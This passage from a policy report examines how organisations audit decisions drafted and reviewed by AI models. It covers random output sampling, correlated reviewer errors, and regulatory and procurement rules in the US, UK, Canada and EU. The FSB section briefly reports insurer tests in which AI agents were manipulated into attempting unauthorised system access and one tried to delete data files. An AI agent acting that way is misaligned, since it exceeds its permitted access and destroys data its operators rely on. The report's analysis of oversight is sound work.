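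An auditor could have learned that the program was failing without reviewing 62,784 cases. If 85% of its decisions were wrong, reading three at random would have given a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error. The program decided roughly 1,800 of these cases a month on its own, so an audit in the first few months could have spared tens of thousands of people, provided somebody had the authority to switch it off.

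### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

From December 2024 to June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the independent assurance review and published the report in July. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problems and alerted journalists.

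A journalist's enquiry about the errors, included in emails from DEWR, listed a supposed book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford among the suspect references. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* reports that Deloitte then had the report checked and confirmed that some references and footnotes were wrong. The department replaced the report with a version dated 26 September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes this version as correcting "a small number" of references and footnotes. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in October and agreed to refund part of its fee of about US$290,000.

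Rudge was independent of both organisations and had a very firm reference standard, which was whether the cited book or judgment existed. But he was an expert who happened to read this report. It wasn't part of a random sample, so the case can't show how often consultants' reports contain invented sources.

The published accounts also don't establish who checked the references before delivery. If several people or models looked them up and accepted them, this was a shared error. It seems more likely that nobody looked them up, in which case an ordinary check before release could have fixed the problem. The government said the corrections did not affect the recommendations, so the case is better evidence of weak checking than of bad advice.

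### Medicare's yearly sample

Unlike these one-off reviews, Medicare's review of its payments is routine. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* describes how Medicare draws a stratified random sample of claims each year from its traditional fee-for-service plan, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Reviewers then decide whether Medicare paid each claim properly under its coverage, coding and payment rules. The claims have already been through the ordinary payment process, and a claim can be reviewed without anyone having complained about it.

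CMS (2026) reports an estimated improper payment rate of 6.55% of spending, or $28.83 billion, for the 2025 fiscal year. The agency stresses that this rate does not measure fraud. Improper payments include underpayments and payments that reviewers had too little information to judge. The insurer would need to keep that last group separate from confirmed errors. Counting every claim with a missing document as wrong would overstate its error rate, but dropping those claims from the sample would lose cases like the knee scan.

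The programme shows that an organisation can audit a random sample of health claims every year and publish the result, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the audits. *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS)*, a page on a US government site that tracks improper payments, credits the agency's corrective actions with a consistent fall in the rate over several years. That may be right, but the rate could also have fallen because doctors kept better records or the rules changed.

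### When is a later review worth its cost?

None of these organisations published a full comparison of its review's costs and savings, so the case for later review has to rest on rougher arguments.

In cytology, the independent laboratory that rescreened a million slides found one missed abnormality for every 140 to 330 slides. The insurer's auditors found a similar rate, one wrong decision per 214 claims, but they spent an hour on each claim, while a cytotechnologist needs only minutes for a slide. OncoLink's *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears* concludes that another computer-assisted system's small effect on false negatives did not justify its extra cost over a 10% manual rescreen.

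That conclusion depended partly on cervical cancer developing slowly and women having regular smears. CDC calculates that a laboratory that misses 25% of lesions will miss the same lesion three years in a row only 1.6% of the time, if the misses are independent. A refused insurance claim gets no routine recheck, so finding one wrong refusal may be worth more than finding one missed lesion, if the insurer acts on it in time.

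Michigan is the strongest example of the need for an early audit, because auditing a handful of cases would have been enough and the harm was large. For Medicare, the savings are plausible but unproven. The 2025 figures imply total spending of about $440 billion, so a programme that lowered the true error rate by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent about $440 million a year in improper payments. The saving would be smaller, because some payments with missing paperwork were for care that patients needed and received.

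| Case | Did later review find errors? | Had several earlier checks missed them? | Was it worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% rescreening of smears | Yes, but it missed most | Usually only one earlier reading | Doubtful |
| Michigan | Yes, in 70% of cases | Yes, where an investigator had also handled the case | Almost certainly, for a small early sample |
| Deloitte | Yes | Unknown | Probably, because looking up references is cheap |
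| Medicare | Yes | Unknown | Plausible |

The mammogram study by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, provides better evidence on shared errors because two radiologists had cleared each patient's earlier images. Reviewers in that study and the Michigan one found mistakes that two checks had missed, but neither study shows that routine sampling would find enough mistakes to justify its cost.

### No direct study of outputs that several models accepted

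No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have audited outputs that several AI models had accepted in a live regulated setting, though a few recent projects come close.

The nearest example is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which examined three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and write the clinical notes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through the products and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors that it rated as important. Claude and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, with a third model to break ties. They upheld 618, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one upheld error. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

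Two clinicians checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld errors they read, but also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they read to be genuine errors. On the face of it, the model panel had cleared notes that were wrong, which is what an auditor of the agreed set would fear most.

But the researchers had told the panel to dismiss anything it could reasonably defend, such as a minor slip or a common way of writing notes. They had also picked the 13 from rejected errors that the panel itself rated as important. So the result doesn't mean the models failed to notice the errors, or that every rejected error was real.

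The instruction affected the results far more than the number of models did. When the researchers gave the same model a lenient instruction on a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, the share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Adding the second model family and the tie-break to the stricter reviewer changed the share of notes with an error by only one percentage point. An insurer could reduce the number of flags without improving its decisions by telling its reviewers to let through any draft they could reasonably defend.

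The study is limited because many of its consultations used actors or scripts and none of its notes came from live care. More importantly, the clinicians reviewed only possible errors that Claude had already flagged. They never saw mistakes that every model missed, so the study can't estimate how many there were.

*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* has the same gap. In December 2025, the researchers used Gemini to search 28 published German-language cancer guidelines for errors, then used GPT to verify and filter Gemini's list. They checked by hand every error that the models flagged. This showed which flags were right, but they would have needed to check a random sample of unflagged passages to learn what both models had missed. The models were also reviewing documents that experts had written, rather than approving another model's work.

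In a live-care pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs under the Utah Office of AI Policy's 12-month *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctors were still reviewing the AI's work seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

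Doctronic also reports a 97% agreement rate, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the rate. A fair test would also have sent the second doctor a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved. All the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

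The company plans to have doctors review decisions after release instead of before. Accounts of the next phase differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample, while Healthesystems describes a later review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Either would be closer to an output audit than anything the pilot has reported so far, especially if the doctors were independent of the company. But it would measure the errors of one AI system, not errors that several models had agreed to accept.

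## What sector regulators require

Doctronic renews prescriptions under an individual agreement with the state of Utah, but most organisations work under the general rules of their sector. Those rules mostly concern the process that produces the outputs, such as how staff test a model and who is responsible for it. A few require a person to check certain outputs before they take effect. Fewer still require anyone to review a sample of finished outputs, and none of the rules described below requires an organisation to measure how many errors all of its model reviewers miss.

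The rules also differ in how binding they are. A regulator can penalise an insurer for breaking a statute. Supervisory guidance usually describes what examiners will look for, and a firm can ignore a voluntary practice if it has a reason to.

### US banks

In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers call SR 26-2, contains the definitions of validation and outcomes analysis given earlier. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it covers the process of managing model risk rather than individual outputs.

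Much of the guidance relies on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model's risks by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A second AI reviewer can't provide this because, although it can flag a draft, it can't make the head of lending withdraw the model that wrote it.

The agencies also advise banks to assess the combined risk of their models, including "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" and anything else that could affect several models at once. This is probably the closest that any regulator described here comes to addressing shared errors. A bank following this advice would record that both its model reviewers came from one vendor or read the same incomplete customer file. But to estimate how many wrong decisions both reviewers accept, the bank would need to check a random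 sample, which the agencies don't ask for.

In their guidance, the agencies suggest that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than examining its theory. But if a bank compared its drafting model with a similar language model, the comparison would miss every error the two had in common.

Internal auditors generally don't repeat the validation either, so a bank could fully follow the guidance without having anyone independent decide any loan a second time.

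The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Suppose a bank calculates a credit score with a conventional statistical model, and a language model uses the score to draft a decision and a letter. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model or any similar models that review its drafts. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes.

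The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that sent out thousands of unlawful refusals could not defend itself by pointing out that the guidance excluded its model.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies planned a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request would only collect views, so any new guidance would come later, and a binding rule would probably take longer still.

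American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to work out the controls for agentic AI themselves. It also cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The 2021 number must have been tiny, since few companies used generative AI then. Even so, a bank deciding how much to audit should probably worry more about customer lawsuits than about SR 26-2.

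### Britain applies its existing rules

British regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, relies heavily on its Consumer Duty. Since July 2023 the duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes those customers get. A firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

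Lawyers have drawn fairly demanding conclusions from this. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm wherever AI influences matters such as pricing, eligibility or customer messages. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) warns that failing to monitor AI outputs could breach the FCA's principles on skill, care and diligence and on management and control. These are law firms' interpretations, not FCA decisions, but they are plausible because a firm could hardly monitor customers' outcomes without looking at any.

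The Consumer Duty is therefore closer to an output audit than anything in the US bank guidance. It binds firms and concerns what happened to customers. But it leaves the method largely to the firm and does not require the people monitoring outcomes to be independent of the claims department. An insurer might decide that counting complaints is enough, even though appeals exposed few of the mistakes in Michigan. Checking a random sample of the cases on which the model reviewers agreed would give the insurer's board much better evidence of whether customers were getting good outcomes.

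The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its schemes for helping firms test AI. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples concentrate on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers expect closer scrutiny of firms' AI. They advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. For the insurer, an audit report would be a useful part of that evidence.

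A parliamentary committee had recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, and firms had found it hard to tell how existing rules applied to new uses of AI. In November, the BCLP lawyer David Rundle argued that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026). If he is right, an insurer will have to use its own error rate and tolerance for error to decide how many claims to read each month from those its model reviewers agreed on.

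Later that month the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products. British firms that use agents now have guidance from their regulator, while SR 26-2 gives US banks no such guidance.

Large British banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. Its statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a "live supervisory expectation with enforcement bite". The statement calls for independent validation, so like SR 26-2 it concerns models and the process around them. Ignoring it is riskier for a bank than ignoring SR 26-2.

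### The Financial Stability Board and Canada

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its practices for AI on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the 12 practices include regular testing and monitoring of AI systems and human oversight in proportion to the risk. Firms can adapt them to their size and use of AI. The final version adds material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

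The practices are voluntary. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a commentary on the June draft, the law firm Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors in many countries. The Financial Stability Board warned in the draft that firms that adopt the practices must still comply with local law.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft described six forms of human oversight. They range from a person approving every decision, through people handling only exceptions, to high-level command of the system, and they include "kill switches" and ways for people to contest a decision. The insurer in the example already uses oversight by exception, because its staff read only the drafts a reviewer flags. It could therefore adopt one of the six forms without anyone reading a decision from the agreed set. The spot-checks the Board suggested in the same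 draft would be a stronger safeguard if independent people carried them out on a random sample.

Some faults call for other methods. The Board's report describes a large life insurer's tests of its AI agents, in which people could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. An insurer should look for such faults before release, because a random sample of claim decisions would be a poor way to find them and the files might be gone by then.

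Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes a broader view of models than the US agencies do. It published its final guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. E-23 includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model, and it applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. OSFI expects institutions to have models reviewed by people independent of the developers and to monitor models in use, with more work on riskier ones.

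OSFI supervises institutions against its guidelines, so a Canadian insurer could not safely treat E-23 as optional, even though it is not a statute. E-23 would cover the drafting model and both model reviewers. The insurer could still meet it by testing each model separately, but those tests would not show how often both reviewers accept the same wrong draft.

### US insurers and refusals of treatment

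States regulate insurance in the United States. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 for states to issue, and about half had done so by 2025. These states expect insurers to keep a written programme for their AI systems that covers governance, risk controls, internal audit, and testing and retesting of the systems' outputs. Insurers may show in other ways that they comply with the law. The bulletin's legal force comes mainly from existing statutes, such as those on unfair claims practices.

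The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, which a group of states began to pilot in 2026. Examiners use it to ask how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, which systems carry high risk and what data those systems use. These questions cover the insurer's process, so an insurer could answer them all accurately without knowing the error rate among decisions its model reviewers agreed on.

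State examiners do read finished outputs in market conduct examinations, where they sample an insurer's past claim files and check whether it handled them lawfully. These examiners are independent of the insurer, so this comes close to an output audit. The NAIC's handbook for examiners uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims, meant to separate occasional mistakes from a general business practice.

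That 7% benchmark is too loose for the insurer's agreed set, where 0.48% of decisions are wrong if the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3. At that rate, a sample of 100 agreed decisions would contain no wrong ones about 62% of the time. Even if the insurer removed both reviewers and released every draft, 5% of which are wrong, a sample of 100 would stay within the benchmark about 87% of the time. The insurer therefore needs a much stricter tolerance of its own.

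The strictest rules concern refusals of treatment. A private insurer that runs a Medicare plan must have a doctor, or another health professional with suitable expertise, review any refusal on grounds of medical necessity before issuing it. California has applied a similar rule to health insurers more widely since January 2025. Only a licensed doctor or another competent, licensed health professional, not an AI tool, may refuse, delay or change care there on those grounds. California also requires insurers to review the performance, use and outcomes of such tools periodically, but the law doesn't require them to check a random sample or use an independent reviewer.

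Under these rules, the imaginary insurer could not send out the knee refusal merely because two models had accepted it, since requiring physiotherapy before a scan would normally count as a medical criterion. Suppose 6,000 of the 91,640 decisions that the reviewers agree on each month are medical refusals. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time clinicians, compared with about 95 staff to read everything.

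Suppose half of the month's 440 wrong decisions are among these refusals, and the clinicians catch 30% of them, the rate assumed earlier for staff who sign off decisions. They would stop 66 wrong refusals and approve the other 154. The knee refusal would probably be among those approved, because the clinician would read the same incomplete file.

The rule also changes what the insurer has to audit. The 6,000 refusals leave the agreed set once a clinician has read them, so an auditor who sampled only that set would miss all 154 wrong refusals that the clinicians approved. The insurer should sample both groups and report them separately, because errors among the refusals got past a clinician as well as two models.

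### Monitoring clinical AI

AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses often counts as a medical device. In the United States, most duties after a device goes on sale fall on its manufacturer, which must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. These duties begin only when somebody connects an event with the device. If an image-reading model overlooks a tumour and the patient's doctors never suspect the software, nobody will file a report.

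The FDA has also considered more systematic monitoring. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance that included advice for manufacturers on monitoring the performance of AI-enabled devices after sale. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure that performance in real use. Neither document requires manufacturers to examine a random sample of outputs.

Many of the systems that hospitals and insurers use to draft text are not medical devices under US law, which excludes software for administrative support, including work on claims and billing. The FDA's device rules would therefore not apply to the insurer's drafting model, and probably not to a model that writes appointment letters.

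The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance for such systems in September 2025. Its recommendations include monitoring AI tools after a hospital starts to use them. The hospital is the right place for this work because it holds later records that the vendor lacks. But a hospital can decline to do it, whereas a US laboratory that reads Pap smears must recheck at least 10% of its negative cases.

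### Drug manufacturing

EU law requires a "Qualified Person", a named expert at the drug manufacturer or importer, to certify every batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition on AI to its guide to good manufacturing practice.

Under that draft, manufacturers should not use language models or other generative AI in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, they could use only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers therefore could not rely on two language models agreeing on a batch's test result, however low the models' error rate.

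Manufacturers could use language models for less critical work, but suitably qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the outputs were fit for purpose. The draft also covers cases where the manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision with its help. The manufacturer would then have to keep records of the person's work, and might have to review or test every output.

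This would leave less for an output audit to find, but it would give up most of the saving in staff time. It also relies on people to catch errors, and trials on automation bias give reason to doubt that they would do so reliably. The draft includes monitoring of a model's performance in use, but not an independent review of a random sample of the outputs that staff approved. The guideline for clinical trials at least separates audit from routine monitoring.

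A consultation draft is not binding, and the Commission may change the text before adopting it. Manufacturers should check the current version before relying on any of these details.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires checks on some individual outputs and monitoring of systems after release. The output check, in Article 14(5), applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system matching a face in a crowd to a name on a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

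Two people can also miss the same error. A blurred photograph of someone who closely resembles the suspect is likely to mislead both. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm 4%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.64, the rough estimate for first and second readers of Pap smears, both would confirm about 14%. The Act's introductory text also allows one of the two to be the person who operates the system, so they need not be independent in the auditor's sense.

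Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and to use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, and it could use this analysis to study how often a drafting model and its reviewers are wrong on the same case. But the Act doesn't require the provider to sample cases at random or to have someone independent decide them again.

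The provider also depends on its customers for much of the evidence. It might never learn that a clinic later found the missing physiotherapy record. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor its operation, tell the provider about certain risks and incidents, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum covers the insurer's audit after three months, but perhaps not a review of a software fault that began a year earlier.

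Most of these duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Its list includes public authorities' decisions on essential benefits, most assessments of people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The list would probably have covered an agency like Michigan's. It does not clearly cover a private insurer's decision on a claim, since that involves neither pricing nor assessing the risk of insuring someone.

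The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may also help the insurer's customers. It restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone and, where it permits them, generally gives people the right to ask for human intervention. Because customers have to ask for it, this intervention would probably expose few of the insurer's errors.

Under the original Act, the duties for these listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Organisations should take the date from the Act as amended, because older summaries may still give the original one.

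### The requirements compared

| Regime | What it requires | Who does it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 26-2 | Review of the process; excludes generative and agentic AI | Independent experts in or outside the bank | No |
| UK Consumer Duty | Monitoring of customers' outcomes, by a method the firm chooses | The firm and its board | Yes |
| UK banks, SS1/23 | Review of the process | Independent validators | As a supervisory expectation |
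| Financial Stability Board | Review of the process; spot-checks suggested | The firm | No |
| Canada, E-23 | Review of the process | Reviewers independent of the developers | As a supervisory expectation, from May 2027 |
| NAIC bulletin | Review of the process, with testing of outputs | The insurer | Through existing state law |
| State market conduct examinations | Later review of a sample of claims | State examiners | Yes |
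| Medicare plans | Check on each medical refusal | A doctor or other suitable professional | Yes |
| California health insurers | Check on each medical refusal; periodic review of the tool's outcomes | A licensed professional; the insurer | Yes |
| US medical devices | Reports of harm and certain malfunctions | Manufacturers and hospitals | Yes |
| EU Annex 22, 2025 draft | No generative AI in critical work; staff answer for outputs elsewhere | The manufacturer's qualified staff | Not as a draft |
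| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Check on each biometric match | Two competent people | Yes, once it applies, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring of the system after release | The provider | Yes, once it applies |

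## What procurement terms and assurance standards require

Contracts can fill some of the gaps that regulators leave. A hospital or insurer can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier provides logs, allows testing and gives notice of changes. It can also ask for a certificate or an outside auditor's report, though neither necessarily covers the accuracy of the outputs.

### Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

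Supply Ontario, the procurement agency of the Canadian province, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which write doctors' consultation notes. During the selection, it gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed the notes the vendors sent back.

The Auditor General of Ontario later examined the purchase but did not test the scribes. According to the auditor's report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the evaluators had found inaccuracies in notes from all 20 approved vendors. Nine vendors' scribes invented information, such as a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, puts omissions at 30% of vendors,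 but that figure counts only the six whose notes were deficient on patients' mental health in both recordings. Seventeen missed key mental health details in at least one recording.

These faults had little effect on who won. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points overall but no minimum on any single criterion, so one that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security could still have reached 437.

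Supply Ontario rejected the auditor general's advice to give these criteria more weight, because it considered the combined weight of its mandatory and scored criteria appropriate. The mandatory stage covered security and comprehensive notes, but vendors only had to state that they complied. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future.

The evaluators also had little outside evidence. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no third-party audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no assessments of threats and privacy risks. The rules let vendors give a date for supplying these documents instead, and all 20 declared that they maintained the necessary documents. When a vendor did submit a security report, the evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but did not check whether it covered AI risks.

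OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review each note, but the AI scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The auditor general wants the software to require a confirmation, and Supply Ontario has agreed to study whether that is feasible. A confirmation shows only that the doctor clicked a button. Doctors have an advantage over the insurer's claims staff because they were present at the consultation, but by the end of a busy day they may not remember which dose they mentioned.

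The test results are a poor guide to the scribes that doctors use now. The purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the tested versions were at least a year old when the audit appeared in May 2026, and vendors may have fixed these faults. Two recordings are also too few to show that a scribe is good. In the more recent study by Fox and colleagues, described earlier, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error that the model panel upheld. A scribe with that error rate would produce two clean notes 47% of the time. Vendors also generated their notes unobserved. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but could have run each recording several times and sent the best result.

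An output audit would give a much better answer, and it would cost little because errors this common don't need a large sample. Auditors could estimate a rate of 31% to within about 9 percentage points by reading 100 randomly chosen notes from real consultations. Clinics would have to keep some recordings, with the patients' consent, so that the auditors could compare the notes with them.

### US memorandum M-25-22

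*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) now requires US federal agencies to secure more rights when they buy AI. Vought issued the memorandum, M-25-22, as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. It does not cover national security systems or AI that a contractor uses incidentally.

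The contracts must let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every three or six months. For an independent evaluation, an agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should be as close as possible to what the system handles in use, and the vendor should have no access to them. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to finish the evaluation, and the contract must not stop the agency from sharing the results internally.

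Secret test cases prevent a vendor from tuning its model to the test, but they are hard to keep secret if the model runs on the vendor's servers, because every case passes through those servers. Agencies can reduce this problem by replacing the cases regularly. They may also let the vendor do the testing, but must then monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

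In the memorandum, "independent" mainly means independent of the vendor, so the officials who chose the system and run it could also evaluate it. If the insurer were a federal agency, it could meet the evaluation requirement by testing its model reviewers on 2,000 secret cases each quarter, without re-deciding any claim on which they had agreed. The right to monitor performance would allow an output audit, but the agency would have to choose to do one.

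Vought's terms on correction are weaker. He encourages agencies to require that vendors fix unacceptable behaviour, and that they either meet performance standards before deploying a new version or restore the old one if the new one fails. He says agencies should also consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages shared contracts for US agencies, has since written a more detailed clause for language models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its purchasing regulations, effective 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause applies when the government buys AI, and generally exempts AI that contractors use internally. It also overrides conflicting terms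 in a vendor's standard agreement, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The clause is mainly meant to protect government data, which explains the title of an early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But several of its terms would also help an auditor.

One is the government's right to run automated assessments of truthfulness, bias and safety, and to suspend use of the model at any time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the government can test the system as deployed and configured for its own users. For an insurer, this would be much better than testing a demonstration copy, because the test would include the insurer's own prompts and settings. It would still miss the intake fault described earlier unless it began with documents arriving from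 a clinic. An automated test also needs correct answers, and if another model supplies them, that model may share the tested model's errors.

Contractors must also provide a summary of an agent's logs, covering its recorded steps, the sources it retrieved and the models that handled each part of the work. Zava notes that the clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Auditors don't need such an explanation to decide the knee claim again, but they need to know which documents the models read and which versions of the models read them. A more serious limit is that contractors must provide only what the system already performs and records, so buyers should specify the records they need before signing.

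The contractor must also give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that worsens performance, truthfulness or safeguards, or that materially increases bias. An insurer with the same term would release about 21,000 agreed decisions in those seven days. The contractor doesn't have to report a change it believes is an improvement, but the insurer would still want to know about it, because its old estimate of the error rate may not apply to the new version.

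When the contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government test the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. These periods suit automated tests better than careful human review. The insurer's audit of 3,000 claims would take about 19 people a month, or about 38 people 15 days.

Buyers may get less time if their contractor uses another company's model, because the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. The contractor must also make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026, with 61 days' notice. A decision the model helped make on 1 October would reach the insurer's auditors in January, a month after the last day they could have rerun it. OpenAI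 had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on the same day as the model's retirement, so a buyer could lose its testing tools along with its model.

At the end of a contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy but could destroy the evidence for a look-back. A buyer should export the logs first or have the contractor delay deleting records the buyer may need.

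| Need | M-25-22 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Encourages documentation for tracking performance | Summaries of agents' recorded steps, through a documented interface |
| Testing | Regular evaluation on data the vendor cannot see | Government's own automated tests of the deployed system |
| Outside audit | No specific right | Government may assess the model itself |
| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider it for new features | Within seven days of identifying a harmful change; time to test a replacement |
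| Correction | Encourages fixes and a return to the old version | Government may suspend use |

Both texts give the government more rights than Ontario obtained, but those rights mostly concern the model. An agency usually holds the letters and decisions it has sent, so it can sample them at random without asking the vendor. It needs a contractual right to the evidence that explains the errors, such as which version of a model reviewer accepted the draft.

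British health bodies have relied more on approving products before use. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told NHS organisations in April 2025 to use only AI scribes registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. NHS England also required vendors to meet clinical requirements on accuracy. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers generally declare their own compliance. Registration therefore gives a hospital someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't measure the share of notes that are wrong.

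### What an AI management certificate covers

Buyers often ask suppliers for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation follows when it develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess its AI's risks and effects on people, choose controls, monitor how well they work, carry out internal audits and correct any failure to meet the requirements. An annex lists possible controls, including testing, monitoring and event logs. The organisation must explain which ones it chose and why it left out the rest.

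A certification body then reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system meets the standard. At the insurer, it might ask how managers monitor the two reviewers. The managers could show it a monthly chart of flagged drafts, minutes of the meeting where they discussed the chart and the record of a change they made afterwards. This evidence could satisfy the standard, which sets no maximum error rate.

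The certifier would see much the same documents whether the reviewers' errors were independent and the insurer issued 200 wrong decisions a month, or the errors always coincided and it issued 1,000. The certificate would be valid in both cases. The insurer would not have misled anyone, because it wouldn't know how many of its decisions were wrong.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, forbids organisations to use a certification mark in a way that suggests their products conform to a standard. A hospital would misuse the mark by printing it on letters to patients as evidence that the letters were correct.

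ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. This should make certificates more reliable, because an auditor with no experience of AI could easily accept a monitoring plan that monitors nothing useful. But even a competent certifier examines the management system and does not re-decide a sample of claims.

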